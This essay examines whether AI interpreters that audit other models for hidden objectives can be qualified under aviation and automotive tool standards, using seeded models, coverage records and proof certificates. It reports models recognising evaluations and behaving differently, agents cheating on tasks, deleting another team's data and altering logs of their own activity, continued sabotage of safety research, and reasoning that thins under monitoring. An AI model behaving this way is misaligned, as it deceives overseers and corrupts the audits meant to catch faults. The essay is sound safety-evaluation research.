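No team can test a tool on every input, so engineers divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the tool should handle in the same way, and test a few members of each. A rule checker that finds the backslash in `path\file.h` will almost certainly find the one in `lib\motor.h`, because it examines the characters one by one and the rest of the name doesn't affect the result.

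Aviation uses this idea to avoid a lot of repeated testing. Pothon describes a scenario for code generators in which the team tests representative input files once, while qualifying the tool, and then claims credit for certain tests on every later version of the product. The team must show that its one-off tests are equivalent to the tests they replace and use equivalent classes of input files.

A person may see "models that hard-code tests" as one class, but an interpreter may not treat its members alike. In the tests by Szablewski and colleagues, the method of planting alone made a large difference. One success on one member proves very little. Even if that member is treated as a random draw from the class, the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

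The solution is to treat each class as a population, draw a sample from it and measure the miss rate, but the number of models needed grows quickly. Suppose a company distinguishes five ways of hard-coding tests and four ways of planting each one. To show a miss rate below 10% in all 20 combinations, it needs at least 29 seeded models for each, or 580 in total. It could pool the combinations and test far fewer, but the result would be an average, which might hide one combination that the interpreter almost always misses. A sensible compromise is to start with a few models in every combination and add more wherever the interpreter fails.

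### Protection between functions

Many conventional tools also do several jobs. In DO-330, "protection" is the mechanism that keeps a tool's other functions from affecting the ones a team relies on. It also lets a team qualify functions at different levels. Pothon's examples of protection are separate memory, separate running time, dividing the tool by function, and switching functions off.

These mechanisms work because each function of an ordinary program can have its own code and data, but a language model's functions share weights. Starting each audit with an empty conversation keeps one audit from influencing the next, but it doesn't keep the model's general knowledge from affecting its judgement about a feature. A company also can't cleanly switch off an unwanted ability. Training the model to lose one skill alters weights that its auditing may depend on, and the new version needs all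 the tests again.

The problem exists even at TQL-5, where DO-330 doesn't require protection. The FAA's 2003 order expected applicants to ensure that a verification tool's unused features had no adverse effect on the features in use. In an interpreter, one such feature is the ability to recall published papers, which Haklay and colleagues found in their agent's language model. This ability is useful elsewhere, but here the interpreter can recall papers instead of doing the investigation the company is paying for.

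Ordinary protection does work around the model. The company can give the interpreter no way to change the subject model's weights, so that it can miss errors but can't insert them. The 2003 order covers a similar case, in which a test tool adds measuring code to a program and removes it afterwards. If nobody checks the result, the tool may have altered the program, so it can insert errors even though engineers use it only for testing. An interpreter does something similar when it swaps activations or steers the subject model during an experiment. A company can rule out lasting damage by running the interpreter on a copy and confirming that the released weights match the original bit for bit.

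### Can a company qualify a narrow use of a general model?

Supporters of qualification can reasonably reply to these difficulties that nobody needs to qualify the language model itself. In DO-178C, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes it, tool qualification earns credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system", and at TQL-5 the team may treat the tool as a black box. By analogy, the company would qualify one interpreter for one job, with a fixed model version and a fixed scaffold. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its experiments, limits its budget and records its verdict. The model's behaviour on other tasks would matter only if it affected that job, and the tests would show how often the job goes wrong.

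Conventional tools already depend on large unqualified components. Kornecki and colleagues report the industry's argument that a tool may run on an operating system such as Windows, whose internal behaviour varies, because only the tool's output has to be consistent. This argument applies less well to an AI interpreter, because its unqualified component decides whether a rule is broken. In a conventional checker, the checker's own code makes that decision and the operating system only carries out its instructions.

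The scaffold can take over part of that decision. For the hard-coding requirement, it could give the subject model the same 30 coding tasks that the model cannot solve, whatever the agent wants to investigate. A model that hard-codes 20% of such tasks would hard-code none of the 30 only about once in 800 attempts, if it behaves in the test as it does in use and each task is an independent trial. The agent would then only need to recognise hard-coding in the answers, and people can test this ability with thousands of labelled examples, without training any seeded models.

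The reply is therefore right about narrow jobs. If a company fixes the whole procedure, measures how often the interpreter misses each class of fault, and repeats the tests after every change, it has the kind of evidence TQL-5 calls for, and better figures than most rule checkers come with. But each step that the scaffold fixes makes the interpreter more like a conventional test, which finds only what its designers thought to look for. Companies want an agent largely because it might notice an objective that nobody had listed, and no fixed set of tasks can establish how often it would miss such an objective.

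## Tools that may notice a test or share faults with the model they examine

Every qualification test relies on the assumptions that the tool behaves in the test as it will in use and that its errors are unrelated to the faults it is meant to find. A company's measurement of an interpreter's miss rate depends on both assumptions, however careful the measurement is.

Tool qualification relies on the assumptions that a tool works the same way in tests as in use, and that its faults are unrelated to those in the work it processes. A compiler meets both assumptions. It applies the same steps to a test program as to flight software, and its faults have nothing to do with the mistakes of the programmers whose code it translates. Engineers can take this so much for granted that no TQL-5 task checks either assumption. A language model may recognise a test and work differently as a result. If it comes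 from the same family as the model it examines, it may also have the fault it is supposed to find.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

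Anthropic noticed the same tendency. In November 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (covered by the news site Help Net Security). According to cheema, the two models between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 scored 35% and 36% on interpretability, so most of the rise from 32% to 43% described earlier came with Mythos 5.2.

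All these figures come from tests of a model's own conduct. An interpreter examines another model, and a test on a seeded model may look to it like any other audit, so it could suspect a test much less often. The 96% figure also has no comparison with ordinary work. If Mythos 5.2 suspects a test just as often during real tasks, it can't use that suspicion to treat tests differently. A company therefore needs to know how often its interpreter suspects a test in real audits as well as in qualification runs.

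In an invented example, an interpreter misses 5% of hidden objectives when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of qualification runs, its measured miss rate is 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 50% = 6.8%, within the draft limit of 1 miss in 10. If it never suspects a test in real audits, it misses half the hidden objectives there. The company would struggle to discover this from its qualification results, because the interpreter would fail to suspect a test on only about two of the 46 seeded models.

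An interpreter could also do worse when its input looked like a test. Its measured miss rate would then be too high, and the company might reject a good tool.

### Whether noticing a test changes behaviour

A model can notice a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Anthropic allows the model to mention that it may be in a test, but encourages it to behave as if the consequences could be real.

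Evidence on whether models manage this is mixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that the targets were simulated can't fully explain those attacks.

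Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, which both examined the case, over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A company would need unusually good evidence to settle the same question about its own interpreter.

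One way to get such evidence is to suppress the internal signs that a model is aware of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, and some measures of alignment got worse. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals for this purpose, because a model may not mention its suspicion in writing. Testing the interpreter requires the same access, so a company that rents the interpreter's language model over the internet can't run the experiment. Even with access, the experiment may not suppress every form of awareness.

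Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A skipped experiment would therefore count against an interpreter even if its log includes a remark that the audit was only a test.

### Cheating on assigned tasks

Even an interpreter that doesn't notice a test could cheat and produce a worthless report, for instance by reporting "not found" without doing the work.

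Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and filed no report.

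| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of language model matters. But a company can't treat these figures as the rate at which its interpreter would fake an audit, because the tasks are different and an average over 25 scenarios may hide large differences between them. An agent that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%. If an audit resembled one of those two, the company would get a useless report every time. The true rates may also be higher if some agents recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved better as a result.

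Cheating can distort the qualification results. UK AISI found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has exploited the task. If an interpreter came across the answer in a file the researchers had left behind, it would appear to have detected the planted behaviour, and its measured miss rate would be too low.

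Tests of models as research assistants resemble an interpreter's work more closely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In a later round, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted. But when AISI gave models unfinished work in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the research, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

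The first finding is encouraging for a company that starts each audit from scratch, but it would be less relevant to an interpreter that takes over a half-finished audit from another agent. AISI adds that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

### Whether cheating could spread between interpreters

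A model that continues sabotage it finds in unfinished work might also copy another agent's cheating. That would matter to a company that runs several interpreters to lower its miss rate, because the benefit depends on the interpreters failing independently.

Suppose five interpreters each find a certain objective half the time when they do the work properly, and one of them skips the work (all figures here are invented). If the other four never see its report and each has a 2% chance of skipping the work too, all five miss the objective about 7% of the time. That rises to about 24% if the four see the report and each has a 40% chance of following its example.

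The remedy is to keep the interpreters separate until each has submitted its conclusions. The company then pays for some duplicated experiments, and no interpreter can build on another's discoveries.

An interpreter might also pick up cheating from the model it examines. When it audits a coding assistant, it may read hundreds of examples of the assistant faking test results. If these examples influenced its own behavior, the interpreter would become least reliable on the models whose faults are most important to catch. A company could check for this by giving the interpreter the same unrelated task after audits of models seeded with this fault and after audits of clean models, then comparing how often it cheats.

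### When the interpreter and the subject model share an origin

A developer's most convenient interpreter is often one of its own models, which it knows well and can run privately. An interpreter and a subject model trained on the same data or with the same flawed reward may have the same fault. For example, an interpreter that learned to treat hard-coded answers as good programming may not report them in the subject model's code.

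Different product names don't guarantee that two models are separate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so if one audited the other, the model would be examining itself. Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem, because the part that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the subject model.

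The overlap can extend to the software that runs the tests. The policy institute IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those models. IAPS warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools meant to test it. Even without ill intent, a model that overlooks a certain kind of mistake in its own work may also overlook it in the test software.

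Safety standards require independence, but they define it through people and organisations. DO-178C requires someone other than the author to perform many of the checks on Level A software, and lets a suitable tool fill that role. At SIL 4, IEC 61508 calls for safety assessors from an independent organisation. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires the assessor to be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product. These rules work because different people exercise separate judgement, even if they had the same education. Two departments that run copies of one language model would be organisationally separate, but both would get their judgement from the same weights. For an interpreter, the company therefore also has to document which weights, training data and reward methods the interpreter shares with the subject model.

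In an ordinary seeded-model test, researchers plant a fault in the subject model but not in the interpreter, so the test measures only how well the interpreter finds faults it doesn't share. In a hypothetical case, an interpreter might miss 30% of the faults it doesn't share and 90% of those it does. The test would show a 30% miss rate, but if half of all real faults were shared, the interpreter would miss 60% of them overall.

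A company could estimate the effect by planting the same behaviour in a copy of the interpreter and comparing the two versions on the same seeded models. This requires training a second set of models. The altered copy is also a different tool, so its results would indicate how serious the problem is but not the original's exact miss rate.

### Making tests resemble real audits

The most direct way to address evaluation awareness is to remove the differences that let a model recognize a test. UK AISI built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source program for alignment evaluations, to simulate realistic working environments. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), models did little better than chance at distinguishing these simulated sessions from records of AISI's real use of a coding agent. The new sessions seemed less like a test than sessions from the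 original Petri in 74% of paired comparisons.

A company could use the records of its own real audits in the same way. Nobody knows the right answers for those audits, so rather than replay them unchanged, the company could replace the real model with a seeded one and keep the instructions, tools and file structure. It could then ask the interpreter's language model to tell the resulting logs from real ones. With 100 logs, half from each source, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 60%.

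Making the tests realistic takes considerable work. For example, if the interpreter can search the subject model's training data, the company has to supply a believable set that includes the data used to plant the behaviour. It must also keep the tests private and update them whenever its real audits change. Even in a realistic setting, the planted behaviour may reveal the test by standing out more than a natural fault would.

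### Reading the interpreter's logs

People can also inspect the log of how the interpreter reached its verdict. This should expose an interpreter that skipped its experiments, if the scaffold writes the log where the agent can't change it. That precaution takes little effort and is clearly justified, since OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity. In those cases their written reasoning still showed what they were doing, according to 凤凰网科技.

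But written reasoning is becoming less complete. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

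AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. A log of experiments is therefore still good evidence of what an interpreter did, but it is weaker evidence of why the interpreter stopped looking, which is what a reader of a "not found" report most wants to know.

Reading the logs also takes time. If a company runs its interpreter 50 times on each of 46 seeded models, reading the resulting 2,300 logs at half an hour each would take one person about 1,150 hours. Human readers can't get through larger collections. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, described earlier, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which at one minute each would have taken a person working 1,800 hours a year about 85 years. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, which was practical but meant relying on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour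 by other Claude models.

### Using an older or separately trained interpreter

An older model from the same developer can't have picked up a fault from training that only the new model received. It may still share faults from data or methods that the developer used for both. It will usually also be a weaker investigator.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what proportion of real faults the newer interpreter shares with the model it examines. With the earlier figures, it misses 30% of the faults it doesn't share and 90% of those it does. If an older interpreter misses 50% of all faults, the newer one is better as long as it shares fewer than a third of them. A seeded-model test can't measure that proportion, so a company would have to estimate it from past faults that turned up in several of its models.

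A model from another developer is more independent of the model it examines, but models from different companies can still fail in the same ways. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of Mythos 5 in models from other providers. The company should therefore test an outside interpreter for the specific faults it worries about, rather than assume the interpreter is independent because another developer made it.

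Using an outside interpreter also compromises secrecy. To investigate the subject model's internals, the interpreter needs activations, and perhaps training data, that the developer would rather not send to a competitor. The developer can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though the best of these are some months behind the leading models. If the developer also wants to use natural language autoencoders, the descriptions will still be written by a model derived from the subject model, whichever interpreter reads them.

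## Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool

A company that can't rule out that its interpreter recognises tests or shares the subject model's faults may never be able to qualify it. Under the standards, the company can instead leave the tool unqualified and check its output, as aviation teams already do with compilers. DO-178C requires no qualification if somebody verifies the output, and under ISO 26262 a reliable check on the output can bring a tool down to TCL1. IEC 61508 accepts output checking as a precaution, but the check doesn't change the tool's class.

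### What checked output is worth

Checking the output usually earns less credit than qualifying the tool. Pothon compares two ways of using a program that generates source code from a design model. A team that qualifies the generator can claim credit for checks on the source code and, if it tested the generator thoroughly enough, for some tests of the compiled program too. Checking the output of an unqualified generator earns credit only for the source code checks, so the team still has to run all the tests.

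In return, the team needs much less evidence. At Level A, a generator whose output nobody checks is TQL-1. A tool that checks the generated code against the model can miss errors but can't introduce them, so it is TQL-5 as long as the team claims no wider credit for it.

The difficult part becomes writing the checker's requirements. A generator's requirement might be "for this part of the model, produce this code". The checker's equivalent is "report an error unless the code for this part is exactly this". The checker must also report any code that nobody asked for, which is harder to specify because extra code can take any form. According to Pothon, the approach has worked for configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the correct content exactly. For source code, teams usually need several checking tools plus manual review.

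### DO-330's conditions

An appendix to DO-330 discusses how a qualified tool can check an unqualified one. It is supporting information, not a binding rule. As Pothon summarises it, a team has to consider four things:

- The checks must cover every objective that applies to the unqualified tool's output. Comparing code with a model can't show how long the code takes to run, for example, so the team has to measure that separately.
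- The qualified tool must have the right configuration and set-up.
- No single error may affect both tools.
- The unqualified tool must not interfere with the qualified one.

To keep the two tools from sharing an error, the appendix suggests that different people develop them, though these people may work for the same organisation. It also suggests using a different technical method for each tool. Pothon adds that two tools written in the same programming language may not count as dissimilar, because a fault in the compiler could affect both.

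### The Kind 2 model checker

A model checker analyses whether a design can ever break a stated rule. If the design can break the rule, the tool produces an error trace, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation, and an engineer can replay the trace to confirm it. Mebsout and Tinelli point out in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* that most model checkers give no evidence when they conclude that a rule always holds. An AI interpreter that reports "nothing found" likewise gives its user no evidence to check.

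Between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins studied this problem for NASA, using a model checker called Kind 2. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) summarises two approaches. A team could qualify Kind 2 itself, a process the researchers simulated, or it could have Kind 2 produce a proof certificate for each result and qualify only the small program that checks the certificates.

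A toy design from Mebsout and Tinelli shows how a short certificate can cover every possible run. It has two inputs and one output, which starts at 1 and at each later step becomes the larger of its previous value and the sum of the current inputs. The rule to prove is that the output is positive whenever both inputs are. The rule holds at the start because 1 is positive, and it holds at every later step because the output is at least the sum of the inputs. These two facts prove the rule for runs of any length without testing each run.

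In general, a certificate consists of a number *k* and a statement *φ* about the design's state. The checker has to confirm three things:

1. *φ* holds in the first *k* states of every run.
2. Whenever *φ* holds in *k* states in a row, it also holds in the next one.
3. Whenever *φ* holds, the rule holds.

Kind 2 passes these three claims to CVC4, a program that solves logical problems about numbers and other data. CVC4 is large and complex, so it also writes out its proof, and a much smaller program checks that proof. The checker has 5,300 lines of code and uses 444 lines of logical rules.

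Kind 2 could also make a mistake earlier, when it translates the engineer's design into logic. To guard against this, the researchers used a second translator from JKind, a tool that a different team wrote in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proves that the two translations always agree on whether the rule holds. A team using Kind 2 still has to trust that the two translators don't share a defect, which is DO-330's common-error condition.

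### Effort and benefits

Conventional qualification takes a lot of work even for a fairly small tool. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the process for Alt-Ergo, a solver of about 10,000 lines of code that Airbus wanted to use on the A350. It took two to three person-months and required a 65-page description and about 600 tests. Each new version requires repeating the work. Tinelli, who leads the Kind 2 project, considers this process infeasible for the major solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines.

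With certificates, the team relies only on the checker, so developers can change Kind 2 as often as they like without requalifying it. Certificates could also help a team that wants to replace tests with a proof. At Level A, doing so requires qualifying the tool to TQL-4, which calls for a full description of the tool. Engineers can write that description much more easily for a 5,300-line checker than for a huge solver.

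Checking the output requires extra computing for every result. In Tinelli's early trials on three large designs, producing and checking the certificate took 3.6 to 4.9 times as long as finding the original answer. In later experiments by Mebsout and Tinelli, the whole process generally took at most ten times as much computing as the original proof. They obtained checked proofs for about 80% of the designs that Kind 2 could verify within five minutes, or 60% when they included the check on the translation.

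The failures do little harm, because the team can see that it has no certificate and do the work another way. A more serious weakness was that the proofs could contain a placeholder rule that allowed any conclusion. CVC4 used this rule where its developers had not finished the proof-writing code. Until they removed the rule, a team would have had to reject any proof that used it, so the share of usable proofs may have been below 80%.

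Certificates also can't show that engineers described the real system correctly. If the design or the rule is wrong, the proof can be valid without establishing anything about the aircraft.

### Proofs written by AI agents

The same approach works for mathematical proofs written by AI agents. If the agents write a proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step. *Certifying proofs for SAT-based model checking* (Griggio, Roveri and Tonetta, 2021) points out that in formal verification, such checkers are usually simpler to certify than the tools that generate the proofs.

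Nobody had to qualify these agents, because a small proof checker verifies every step of the result. It doesn't matter if the agents give different answers on different days, follow bad ideas or misunderstand a textbook. People still need to confirm that the formal definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend, and that the agents haven't added unproved assumptions, but this is far less work than reading the whole proof.

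A claim that something doesn't exist can be checked if it comes with a proof. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A proof establishes this, whereas a computer search that found no solutions could not, however long it ran.

An interpreter can't supply such a proof that a model has no hidden objective. Somebody would first have to define "hidden objective" as a precise property of the model's weights, and then find a way to derive its absence from them. An interpreter's experiments are more like the computer search.

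### Re-testing a positive finding

When an interpreter does find something, a company can check it without trusting the interpreter. Suppose it reports that a coding assistant hard-codes tests and that a particular feature drives this. A separate program can run the assistant on 200 new tasks that the assistant can't solve, then repeat them with the feature suppressed. If the assistant hard-codes 80 answers in the first run and only 10 in the second, the feature probably matters. The program should also suppress an unrelated feature by the same amount. If the assistant still hard-coded about 80 answers, the drop to 10 would not be a side effect of tampering with the activations.

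DO-330's conditions are a good guide to designing this re-test:

- **Coverage.** The experiment can confirm that the assistant hard-codes tests and that the feature influences this. It can't confirm that the assistant does so because it wants high scores, so the company should treat the motive as unverified.
- **Set-up.** If the program suppresses the feature too strongly, the assistant may stop hard-coding only because it can no longer write code. The program should therefore also measure how well the assistant does on tasks it can solve.
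- **Common errors.** A language model from the same family might share the interpreter's idea of what counts as hard-coding. An ordinary program can instead run each answer on fresh inputs, where a hard-coded answer will usually fail. An honest mistake can fail too, so a person should read the doubtful cases.
- **Interference.** The interpreter must not be able to choose the 200 tasks or edit the results.

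The result is statistical evidence rather than proof, but a company can repeat the experiment on as many tasks as it likes. If the company acts only on findings that pass, the interpreter's false alarms waste time but do little other harm.

Checking a tool's output only partly removes the need to qualify the tool, because the aviation rules also require verification of the activity that the tool took over. Re-testing ten findings from an AI interpreter, for example, can confirm those findings but doesn't verify the search that produced them.

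### What a coverage record could contain

A "nothing found" report gives a checker nothing to test unless the company also knows what the interpreter examined. Requirement H5 already calls for a list of prompts and model parts. A fuller coverage record for the hard-coding audit might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Entry | Example | How people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3,000 coding tasks drawn at random from users' requests, with the answers | Run the tasks again and count hard-coded answers |
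| Internals | 10,000 features cleared, out of 1 million; layers and token positions read | Re-test a random sample of the cleared features |
| Hypotheses | 14 ideas tested, with the result of each | Look for an obvious idea that is missing |
| Sensitivity | The same experiments exposed a seeded copy that hard-codes 20% of the time, but not one that does so 5% of the time | Judge how large a fault could have escaped |
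| Unfinished work | One tool failure; two leads dropped when the budget ran out | Decide whether to resume the audit |

As with the interpreter's log, the scaffold should write this record.

When a check finds no problems, a good record of it can support a limited claim. If the assistant hard-coded none of the 3,000 tasks, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant hard-codes fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of that kind, provided it doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test. Anyone can check the claim by repeating the runs and recounting the answers.

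### Why the record falls short of proof

Suppose the assistant hard-codes only when a request mentions a particular software library, which happens in 1 request in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 tasks mentions it, in which case the interpreter would be shown only normal behaviour. The company would need about 30,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If users send a million requests a day, the assistant will hard-code in response to about 100 of them.

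Sampling the interpreter's internal work has a similar limit. Suppose researchers re-test 300 of the 10,000 features that the interpreter cleared and find no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that it wrongly cleared fewer than 1% of them, but there could still be almost 100 mistakes. One wrongly cleared feature could hide an objective, and the other 990,000 features remain unexamined.

Even if the interpreter examined all million features, an objective might depend on a pattern that the feature dictionary doesn't contain. Test coverage is clearer in ordinary software, because a program has a fixed number of branches and engineers can count how many the tests ran. Nobody can list all the objectives a model might have, so a company can't calculate what share of them the interpreter ruled out.

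Kind 2's certificates avoid this problem because they show that the rule carries over from each step of a run to the next. No comparable argument extends an interpreter's result from the 3,000 tasks it tried to a request it has never seen. The company can use a coverage record to expose a careless audit and put limits on common faults. For rare or unexpected faults, the company still depends on the interpreter's measured miss rate or on other audits.

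### Claiming less credit

If a company can neither qualify the interpreter for the job it had in mind nor check the output fully, it can rely on the interpreter for less. This is the choice DO-330 already gives a team that lacks the records for TQL-4. For an interpreter, at the strictest integrity levels, the classification changes as follows:

| Original plan | Reduced claim | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 (2010) |
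|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model on "nothing found" alone | Count the result as one of three audits | TQL-4 to TQL-5 | TCL3 to TCL2 | T2, unchanged |
| Count "nothing found" as one of three audits | Use only confirmed findings, and have people do the third audit | TQL-5 to none | TCL2 to TCL1 | T2, unchanged |
| Retrain the model automatically on the findings | Fully and independently verify the retrained model | TQL-1 to none | TCL3 to TCL1 | T3, unchanged |

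Each step down adds work. In the first row, the company has to restore two audits, and it gets TCL2 only if it has reason to think they would catch much of what the interpreter misses. The last row is the hardest because full verification of the retrained model includes another search for hidden objectives, and the company would need high confidence in that search to justify TCL1.

A company can also make a claim about something narrower, as the draft requirements for hard-coding do. Narrowing the claim doesn't change the TQL, because the interpreter still replaces the same kind of check, but it makes it possible to get the evidence.

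An interpreter can be worth running even when the company claims no credit for it. Suppose human researchers working alone would miss 30% of hidden objectives, and the interpreter's confirmed findings lead them to a third of those. They would then miss 20%, as long as they still searched as hard as before. The company would save no audit work, but it would release fewer models with a hidden objective.
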